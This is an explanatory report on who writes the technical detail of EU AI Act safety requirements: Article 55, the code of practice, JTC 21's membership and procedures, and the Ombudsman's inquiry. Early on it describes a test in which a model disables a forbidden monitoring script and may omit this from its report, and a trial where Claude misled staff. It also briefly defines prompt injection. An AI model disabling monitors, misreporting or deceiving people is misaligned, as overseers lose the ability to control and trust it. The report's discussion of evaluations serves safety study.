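# Who writes the technical detail of AI safety requirements, and with what expertise

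## How does a safety law acquire its technical detail?

Laws on AI safety mostly state goals. Standards committees, officials, appointed experts and AI companies then work out what a developer has to test, document and fix. The best-known of these laws is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and which covers any company that puts AI on the European market, wherever it is based. EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, notes in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025) that the Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models. A system is a working product, such as software that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform many tasks and go into many products.

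The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The provider of such a model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market.

### One sentence of Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect their models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees general-purpose models.

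An engineer would struggle to plan the tests from this sentence alone. The article names no method apart from adversarial testing and lists no particular hazards. It does not specify how much effort the testing deserves, although a few afternoons of prompting and several months of work by specialists can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. It sets no threshold for an acceptable result, and it does not require anyone outside the company to run or repeat the tests. The word "standardised" is also a difficulty, because it presupposes that somebody has already agreed on the protocols.

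Two kinds of test matter most for severe harm. One is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something that enables such harm. For example, testers might recruit people without training in biology and split them into two groups, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and the model. Both groups try to plan a laboratory procedure that serves as a harmless stand-in for work on a pathogen, and experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the group with the model does much better, the model gives real help to novices.

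A misalignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by deceiving them. Testers might ask a model to speed up a program inside a simulated company, where a monitoring script slows everything down and the instructions forbid touching the script. They run the task several hundred times, count how often the model switches the script off, and check whether its final report discloses this. While the first experiment measures what the model can do, this one measures how often it does something it should not, in a situation the testers have chosen.

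Tests of ability and tests of conduct can overlap in practice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine to see whether it could manage a simple business on its own. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. The trial also produced evidence about Claude's conduct, because it misled staff and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

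People who design tests of the second kind are alignment researchers, a term that covers anyone whose technical work is on making AI systems pursue intended goals or detecting when they do not. Designing the pathogen experiment does not alone make a biosecurity specialist an alignment researcher, nor does expertise in product certification, data protection or algorithmic bias. A drafting committee may need these experts' knowledge just as much as an alignment researcher's.

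### From statute to company policy

Several kinds of text can supply the detail that Article 55 leaves out. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels at which people specify a legal duty. Lawmakers state it in general terms, regulators and standards bodies work out what it means for particular technologies, and engineers turn it into software requirements and tests. The list below divides the texts more finely, in rough order of legal force.

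| Text | Who writes it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | European Parliament and Council | It risks a fine and, in urgent cases, an order that keeps its model off the market |
| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member states | It risks the statute's penalties, where the act spells out a statutory duty |
| Common specification | The Commission, if standards fail to arrive or fall short | It has to justify a solution at least as good |
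| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | It has to prove compliance some other way |
| Code of practice | Participants whom the AI Office brings together | It has to prove compliance some other way |
| Official guidance | Usually the Commission | It faces no penalty for that alone, but the enforcer probably reads the law differently |
| Company policy | The company | Nothing, unless another text gives the policy force |

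Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, if they infringe the Act intentionally or negligently.

An implementing act is a binding regulation that the Commission adopts under a power in the statute, and it can add a lot to what the statute says. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and it allows the Commission to request access to the model, "including source code". In July 2026 the Commission filled in the details with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can now extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can order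 the company to disable logging that would record what the evaluators do. Before it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation partly settles who checks a model, but the Commission does not have to carry out these evaluations, and the regulation does not tell a company how to test its own model.

The Commission can write technical detail itself through common specifications, which it adopts as implementing acts and which offer a means of complying with the Act. Article 41 allows this only if the Commission has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, paid too little attention to fundamental rights or departed from the request. It also requires that no suitable standard is expected soon. If one arrives later, the Commission must repeal the parts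 of its specification that the standard covers.

The EU's preferred instrument is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how AI standards are made. The Commission first issues a standardisation request, a formal order that fixes the subjects. One or more of three bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, then write the text. The Commission checks the text against the law and its own request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

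European product law has worked this way since 1985, with "essential requirements" in the statute and technical details in standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it finds inadequate, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content during drafting, and it calls standardisation a "private, independently operating activity". Corporate Europe Observatory, the civil society organisation whose complaint led to the inquiry, objects that these private texts have public effects. It argues, citing the EU Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public should be able to see who drafts them.

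A code of practice is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under Article 56 the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw one up, and civil society organisations, academics and independent experts may support the work. If the provider of a model with systemic risk follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

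Following a code of practice brings a weaker legal benefit than following a harmonised standard. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council wrote that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the law does not presume that the signatory complies. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, which would have narrowed the difference. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

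The same amendment also dropped the binding template that the Commission was due to set for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission will instead issue guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. In such guidance, the Commission explains to companies how it interprets the law, but courts can disagree.

The lowest level consists of the companies' own documents. A frontier framework sets out how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Without legal backing, it is a promise that the company can rewrite, though some US states have begun to attach legal duties to such documents.

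The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 addresses questions that Article 55 of the AI Act leaves open, but it lets the companies that sign it decide much of the detail. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of both capabilities and behavioural tendencies. The methods they can use include studies of how much a model helps human users. Each company then writes a framework in which it decides when to run lighter tests, defines its own risk tiers, and states and justifies which level of risk it will accept. At least one tier must describe a level that none of its models has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin, in part because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do.

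Under the code, a company may go ahead with development and release only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must give the AI Office its whole framework, unredacted, within five business days of completing it. But the legislature left the code to settle what counts as an acceptable result, arguably the most consequential of the open questions, and the code left that decision to the company.

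### Standards for high-risk systems, a code for models

Different groups write the technical detail for the AI Act's two main sets of duties. For high-risk systems, the detail is set out in standards. According to Gardhouse and colleagues' summary of the rules, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including the administration of justice and access to education. The standards are written by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the committee as dominated by a few large companies. The Commission sent its first standardisation request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.

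The standards work has run late, and the Commission had no finished standard to cite when it answered the Ombudsman. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Parliament and Council have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Their reasons included the slow appointment of national authorities and the missing standards, so a committee with no legislative power helped to change the date in the statute by missing its deadlines.

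For general-purpose models, the technical detail is set out in the code. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to all providers. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission. These companies' duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments did not defer them, according to the law firm Steptoe.

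The Act allows standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Article 40 offers the presumption of conformity to both, and Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. But the title of the standardisation request that JTC 21 is working on refers to high-risk AI systems, and the request does not cover the evaluation of models with systemic risk.

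Tests for catastrophic capabilities and for misalignment depend mainly on the code because the high-risk category is defined largely by what a product is for. No company lists making pathogens as an intended use, and a tendency to deceive is not a use at all. The risks that Parliament and Council associate with high-risk systems do include unpredictable model behaviour and poor robustness, along with bias and lack of transparency. A standard on robustness might therefore catch some misaligned conduct in, say, a recruitment tool, but it would not oblige anyone to find out whether the underlying model can help with a weapon. Gardhouse and colleagues observe the same division in their study of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. They find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code contains extensive measures against it.

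An evaluation that exists only in the code can gain more legal force. The Commission could request a harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55 and cite it once the standards bodies deliver it. If they don't, the Commission could write a common specification. If the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could also set common rules through an implementing act under Article 56. All three routes depend on the Commission choosing to act, and the first could take years, judging by JTC 21's pace so far.

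Opinions differ on whether that is a design fault. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that wide discretion for providers, together with industry's part in writing standards, could dilute the constraints on AI agents. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues see value in leaving requirements open for a while. They argue that nobody can remove legal uncertainty in advance, and that developers, auditors and regulators learn what an abstract requirement means by trying to apply it, so fixing the details too early would cut that learning short. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much anyone has learned. It seems most persuasive for misalignment evaluations, where a method that looks sound now may look naive a year later. But it also depends on the lessons being written into firmer texts, and the deletion of the power to approve codes has removed the most direct way to do that.

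## Who sits on the committee writing the EU's AI standards?

JTC 21 is writing the standards that most companies will use to work out what the AI Act requires of a high-risk system. Its parent bodies, CEN and CENELEC, do not publish a list of the committee's members, so outsiders have to rely on two counts, which disagree about who holds the majority. Companies and consultancies hold it in one count, while civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together hold it in the other.

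### Delegations, experts and observers

Most people join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. A company that pays the national body's membership fee can ask for a place in the national delegation. Each country also has a mirror committee, which decides how the country votes in a European or international standards committee. The delegation presents the agreed position at JTC 21's plenary meetings.

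The committee drafts its standards in five working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers and no longer for their countries, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. The investigation draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is not a neutral source, but it explains its method and gives the most detailed public figures on the committee.

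Four organisations attend under a 2012 EU regulation that guarantees small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers a voice in standard-setting. They are Small Business Standards (SBS), ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They can join the discussions but cannot vote.

Their involvement varies a lot, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. SBS chairs the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, which it set up with SBS in January 2023. ECOS seems to follow the work without taking part in technical discussions. Other civil society groups also take part, including 5Rights, which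 works on children's rights, and Algorithm Audit.

SBS represents businesses, although people often call all four of these organisations "societal". Like Microsoft, its members will have to comply with whatever the committee writes, but they may want very different standards, above all ones that are cheaper to follow.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit in charge of regulation and compliance. They attend meetings at every level, explain what the law requires and comment on drafts, but do not write the standards and have no vote.

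### Counting members on LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory asked JTC 21's secretariat for a list of participants and received no answer, so it compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", included people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference speaker profiles.

Of the 143 people identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 were in none of these groups.

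Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership, although several insiders told it the list seemed accurate. It also sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member disclose their membership more readily than others, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee, while ministry officials have little to gain from doing so. If this difference affects who discloses, the count probably overstates the share of consultants.

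More than half of the corporate representatives work for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, work for US companies, which is roughly as many as civil society has. This headcount gives limited support to the investigation's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". But the largest multinationals each send several people, while most European companies have only one. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and six former IBM representatives.

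The interviews provide the stronger evidence for the claim. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and place an expert in each delegation. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, though a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed.

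Consultants make this harder to trace, because participants in a JTC 21 meeting learn only a speaker's name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. Some interviewees suspected that large companies pay consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Corporate Europe Observatory names no consultant who has done this, and the present rules would make the suspicion difficult to prove or disprove.

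A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which allows a check that does not depend on LinkedIn:

- In France, industry makes up more than half of the committee, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all have several participants.
- In the United Kingdom, which still takes part in European standardisation despite Brexit, industry also has more than half of the 89 members. About one in five is an academic, and two come from civil society.
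- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. The committee includes more branches of the Dutch company Philips than civil society organisations.

Three countries are a small sample, and countries that publish their lists may differ from those that do not. Still, the results make it unlikely that the LinkedIn count shows a corporate majority only because of who uses LinkedIn. The results also matter because the mirror committees decide the national votes.

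### A questionnaire with the opposite result

The European Commission at first acknowledged the corporate majority, writing in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent on 8 January, that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and added that civil society was clearly better represented than in work on other safety laws.

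In its reply to the Ombudsman thirteen months later, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness task group had launched on 14 March 2025. The questionnaire covered the diversity of the working groups, including members' nationality, gender and the interests they represented. Based on the results, the Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

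The Commission did not say how many people received the questionnaire, how many answered, or each group's share. The results are on an internal platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check them. The Commission also did not explain why its account of the majority had changed. It has repeatedly encouraged national authorities to join JTC 21, and some may have done so, but the questionnaire went out only nine weeks after the January statement.

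More likely, the two counts classify people differently. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". If only seven of the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample were counted as independent, industry would have 71 of the 143 people, slightly less than half. If all 24 were, its share would fall to 38%. (Both figures assume that the 29 people outside the main groups do not belong to industry.) The two counts could therefore describe much the same committee.

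People also chose whether to appear in either count. Those who care about diversity in standard-setting were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire from a task group chaired by a trade union representative. The LinkedIn count is most likely to include people who benefit professionally from mentioning JTC 21. These effects would push the results in opposite directions, though nobody has measured either.

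The size of the committee is uncertain too. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57 of them. If there were exactly 200, and the 143 it found were classified correctly, industry's share would be 39% if none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies and 68% if all of them did. Industry could therefore be either a majority or a minority. Including the national mirror committees would raise the total further, since the British and Dutch ones alone list 141 members.

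Most of these people probably have little influence on the text. An officer active in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice, and that "people who actually write the standards, it is maximum five". This is one anonymous person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, the employers of those five people matter more than who makes up the full membership, and neither count identifies them. The published results also do not sort people by technical speciality, so they cannot show whether the committee includes any alignment researchers.

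### Industry's role and the cost of taking part

The Commission says industry has a central role partly because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with experience of the industry. It also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part in writing harmonised standards, because they are the main users and follow the standards to gain legal certainty.

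These are good reasons to include companies on the committee, since without them it could easily write a test that nobody can run, or one that fits last year's products. They are weaker reasons to give companies a majority, particularly under this law. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights. An engineer who builds recruitment software may know best how to measure its error rates for different groups of applicants. But that knowledge doesn't determine how large a difference is acceptable, and the engineer's employer benefits from a lenient answer.

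Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long worked in European standard-setting, takes a similar view. She accepts that leaving technical details to standards keeps laws from becoming even more complex, but objects to handing decisions about fundamental rights to private organisations.

Money also affects who can take part. The EU gives grants to the four organisations with guarantees under the 2012 regulation, averaging EUR 1.65 million a year for SBS, EUR 1.37 million for ANEC, EUR 833,000 for ECOS and EUR 366,000 for ETUC. The total, about EUR 4.2 million a year, has to cover their work on standards in every field, not only AI. The Commission concluded in a June 2025 evaluation that EU funding mostly offsets their costs.

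Participants describe a heavier burden. Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting everyone's feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the documents, while some colleagues had twenty years' experience of the procedures. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits "mobilise everything they can".

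These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the evaluation covers four organisations that receive regular EU support. A university researcher or a small campaign group has no such operating grant, though the Commission has also funded projects to help civil society and small companies take part. Even for the four, the evaluation lists the long duration of the work, its cost and a lack of experience with standardisation as continuing difficulties. A multinational can easily afford the fee for joining a national body.

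### What members may reveal

CEN and CENELEC have a code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as committing participants to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the Commission reproduces in its reply, applies only when a participant uses information missing from the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. It does not stop members from advertising their own seats on LinkedIn, because it covers only other people's identities.

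Participants seem to understand the restrictions more broadly. One source told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee". A separate rule keeps working documents within the bodies cooperating on the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the process, therefore refers readers to their national standards body for details of any standard still in progress.

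Even the Commission, which oversees JTC 21, cannot easily find out whom the committee's members work for. Its officials can open a list of members on the internal platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics on how many members come from industry or civil society.

CEN and CENELEC reply that they have been more open about AI than is usual for other standards. JTC 21 has a public website and a LinkedIn group, and ETUC's newsletter has about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of several dozen work items, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. Once a draft is complete, the national bodies run a public enquiry in which anyone can comment on it. These measures help outsiders follow the subjects and, eventually, the text, but not find out who wrote it.

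### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk management. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission answered the request in August, saying it did not hold the documents.

The complaint asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make sure consultants disclose their clients. It also called for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests. It proposed using the Commission's rules for the expert groups that advise it on draft laws and policy as a model.

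The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, she sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

The Commission rejected the expert-group model in its reply of February 2026. Members of those groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that if JTC 21 adopted the same obligation, companies that provide AI systems could no longer take part, and the committee would lose technical expertise it badly needs.

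This is a serious objection to copying the rules in full, since almost any AI company has an interest in how strict the standards are. But it does not apply to the request for disclosure, because a Microsoft engineer could name their employer, and a consultant could name a client, without either having to leave. The Commission was much more tentative about disclosure, saying that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The expert groups are not fully open either. In an earlier inquiry, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission should list undisclosed documents in the groups' minutes so that the public would know what to request.

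There was also a legal disagreement about whether the minutes and drafts should be public. In the 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the EU Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only after the Official Journal cites it, and concludes that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It says it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

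In her letter of 30 April 2026, which appears in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho welcomed the Commission's explanations of how it monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive. But she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency. A right of access that begins only when a standard is cited in the Official Journal comes too late for anyone who wants to challenge the committee's balance while it is still drafting.

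Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she reached this conclusion because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable throughout the process, and because the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. She also noted that the Commission is working to increase civil society's participation.

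The Commission had given her some evidence on each point. CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, including on how they have enabled small companies and societal groups to take part. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, such as the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission's own staff will also do the final assessment. For earlier standards, the Commission used the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has several people on JTC 21.

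The decision clears the Commission of maladministration, but it does not establish which count of JTC 21's members is right. Anjinho also stressed that transparency is important in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Two days later, her office published a notice of this request, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which maintains that the standards bodies' rules of procedure are an internal matter for those bodies.

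Legislation could change those rules. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would repeal the 2012 one (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The four organisations' right to take part is also based on the 2012 regulation. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes plans to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms. While Parliament and Council negotiate the text, they could add a duty to publish the employers and clients of everyone who helps draft a harmonised standard.

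## How do the committee's procedures shape what the standards require?

The Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act in May 2023. By late October 2026 it had cited only one, on quality management (how a company organises its work so that its products comply with the law). A standard normally goes through a fixed series of stages, and at each stage different people can add, weaken or block a requirement.

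### From the request to the national vote

Suppose an expert on JTC 21 wants companies to test recruitment software separately for each age group of applicants. The subject first has to fall within the standardisation request, which the Commission drafts with the standards bodies, experts from the member states, and the four organisations to which EU law guarantees a voice. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that much of the negotiation over substance happens before the Commission issues the request. Their evidence includes ten off-the-record interviews, which other researchers cannot check.

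The standards bodies then accept or refuse the request. If they accept, the Commission can only advise on the content. The committee may also write standards on subjects outside the request, but those standards do not give a presumption of conformity. The expert's proposal passes this stage because the request covers data quality and bias.

The Commission also chooses which body receives the request. It left out ETSI, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Companies can join ETSI directly, whereas CEN and CENELEC work through national standards bodies. In 2022 the Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders. An amendment to EU law that year reserved decisions on standards the Commission requests for the national standards bodies in all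 three organisations.

Next, a project editor assembles a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change later. If no company's policy mentions age groups, for example, an expert who wants them covered has to write the passage and persuade the others to include it.

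The working group then discusses the draft until it reaches consensus, which means that no important group maintains a serious objection, even if some members disagree. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges when that point has come. A company that dislikes the age-group test may not be able to get it deleted, but it can press for "should test" instead of "shall test", or for the words "where appropriate". Experts from civil society can object too, and several told Corporate Europe Observatory that they make a difference at this stage. One policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that the Commission's observers achieve more in these meetings through knowledge and good arguments than through political pressure.

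The national bodies then vote and collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry, so a determined national delegation can still get "shall" restored. A formal vote normally follows, in which the national bodies accept or reject the text but no longer rewrite it. Trade unions and consumer groups have no vote, so they have to win over the mirror committees country by country. Even a delegate bound by an agreed position has some choice in how to present it. One expert said, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

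### The Commission's checklist

Commission officials assess the finished standard against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, originally for outside consultants. According to the European Commission, it includes these criteria:

- The requirements fit with EU legislation.
- The standard does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
- The wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
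- The tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance objectively.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

The words "where appropriate" would probably fail the third criterion, because each company could decide when testing by age group is appropriate. A duty to employ a qualified statistician would fail the fifth criterion.

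The second and third criteria are hard to satisfy together. Article 9 of the Act requires the risks that remain after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable". If the committee sets the largest acceptable difference between age groups, it comes close to interpreting the law, but if it sets no figure, it leaves the company a choice. The committee can avoid the problem by prescribing a procedure, such as requiring the company to measure the difference, record it and justify its decision. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to concentrate on process, and that this makes an outcome harder to enforce. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every required step and the harm could still remain.

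Officials used the same checklist in their February 2025 review of the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards relate to each other. The Commission has not said whether the drafts were too vague or too detailed, but because the checklist focuses so heavily on arbitrary choices, officials using it are more likely to find vagueness.

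The Commission has more power to block a weak standard than to get a stronger one written. If a standard fails the assessment, the Commission can refuse to cite it but cannot rewrite it. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

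### The influence of SC 42

Many European standards begin as international ones. CEN has a cooperation agreement with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and CENELEC has one with IEC, which covers electrical technology. Both agreements give priority to international work if it meets European legal and market needs. In 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC.

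SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has 51 participating members, including the national bodies of the United States and China. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that it had published or was developing in November 2025. About 20 of these were also on JTC 21's work plan as contributions to harmonised standards. Some experts sit on both committees, and companies are prominent in SC 42. When Corporate Europe Observatory investigated, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

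Civil society has a weaker position at ISO and IEC. Four organisations have guaranteed access to European committees, but at ISO and IEC the national members of each committee decide whether to admit them. Some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards. SC 42 may therefore settle a question before the text reaches JTC 21, where a trade union could have contested it.

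The text may also contain recommendations where European law needs requirements. In a standard, "shall" introduces a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a company that ignores every recommendation still conforms. If the Commission cited a standard made up only of recommendations, a company could gain the presumption of conformity without following any of them.

Replacing "should" with "shall" rarely turns SC 42's guidance into a requirement that anyone can verify. "Should consider testing for bias" would become "shall consider testing for bias", which a company can satisfy by thinking about testing without doing any. JTC 21 has to specify what the company tests, by what method and how anyone can verify the result, which means negotiating the points that SC 42 left open.

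Cybersecurity is a current example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 27090, an international document that reached its final draft stage in March 2026. The document covers threats specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. But it contains no testable requirements, so JTC 21 is writing a separate cybersecurity standard and can use ISO/IEC 27090 only as a source of ideas.

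An expert active on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often limited international standards to recommendations, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". This is one anonymous account. SC 42 also writes standards for countries with very different AI laws, or none, which would make firm requirements harder to agree on even without lobbying.

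### The quality management standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. SC 42 already had a standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It contains requirements, and companies can be certified to it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, large US technology companies pressed JTC 21 to adopt it for Article 17. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 at SC 42 and was also the editor of JTC 21's quality management project.

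Adopting it would have saved work, and companies that already followed it would have had little to change. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing differences in the two management systems' purposes and definitions of "risk".

ISO/IEC 42001 covers risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a company might sell recruitment software that wrongly rejects older applicants. If the applicants never find out, the company is unlikely to face lawsuits or lose customers, so the risk to the organisation is small. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants still counts. The expert who sat on both committees said that the international definition of risk would have let companies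 balance profit against human rights, and that nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

Hallensleben gave another reason, that ISO/IEC 42001 refers to an organisation and its processes while the Act refers to products. This seems less decisive, because Article 17 regulates how a provider organises its work, so any standard for it has to do the same. The Commission's preference for requirements on the product also fits Article 17 poorly. The disagreement about risk was more serious, since it affects what the whole system is meant to prevent. Nannini and colleagues doubt that an annex to the international standard could have resolved it.

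As a compromise, JTC 21 decided to write its own text but go through the international standard line by line, keeping what fitted and diverging where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the subject at the international level. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no direct evidence of this, and the Commission's ruling suggests that the objections to ISO/IEC 42001 had substance.

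The public enquiry on the new draft ran from autumn 2025 to January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements.

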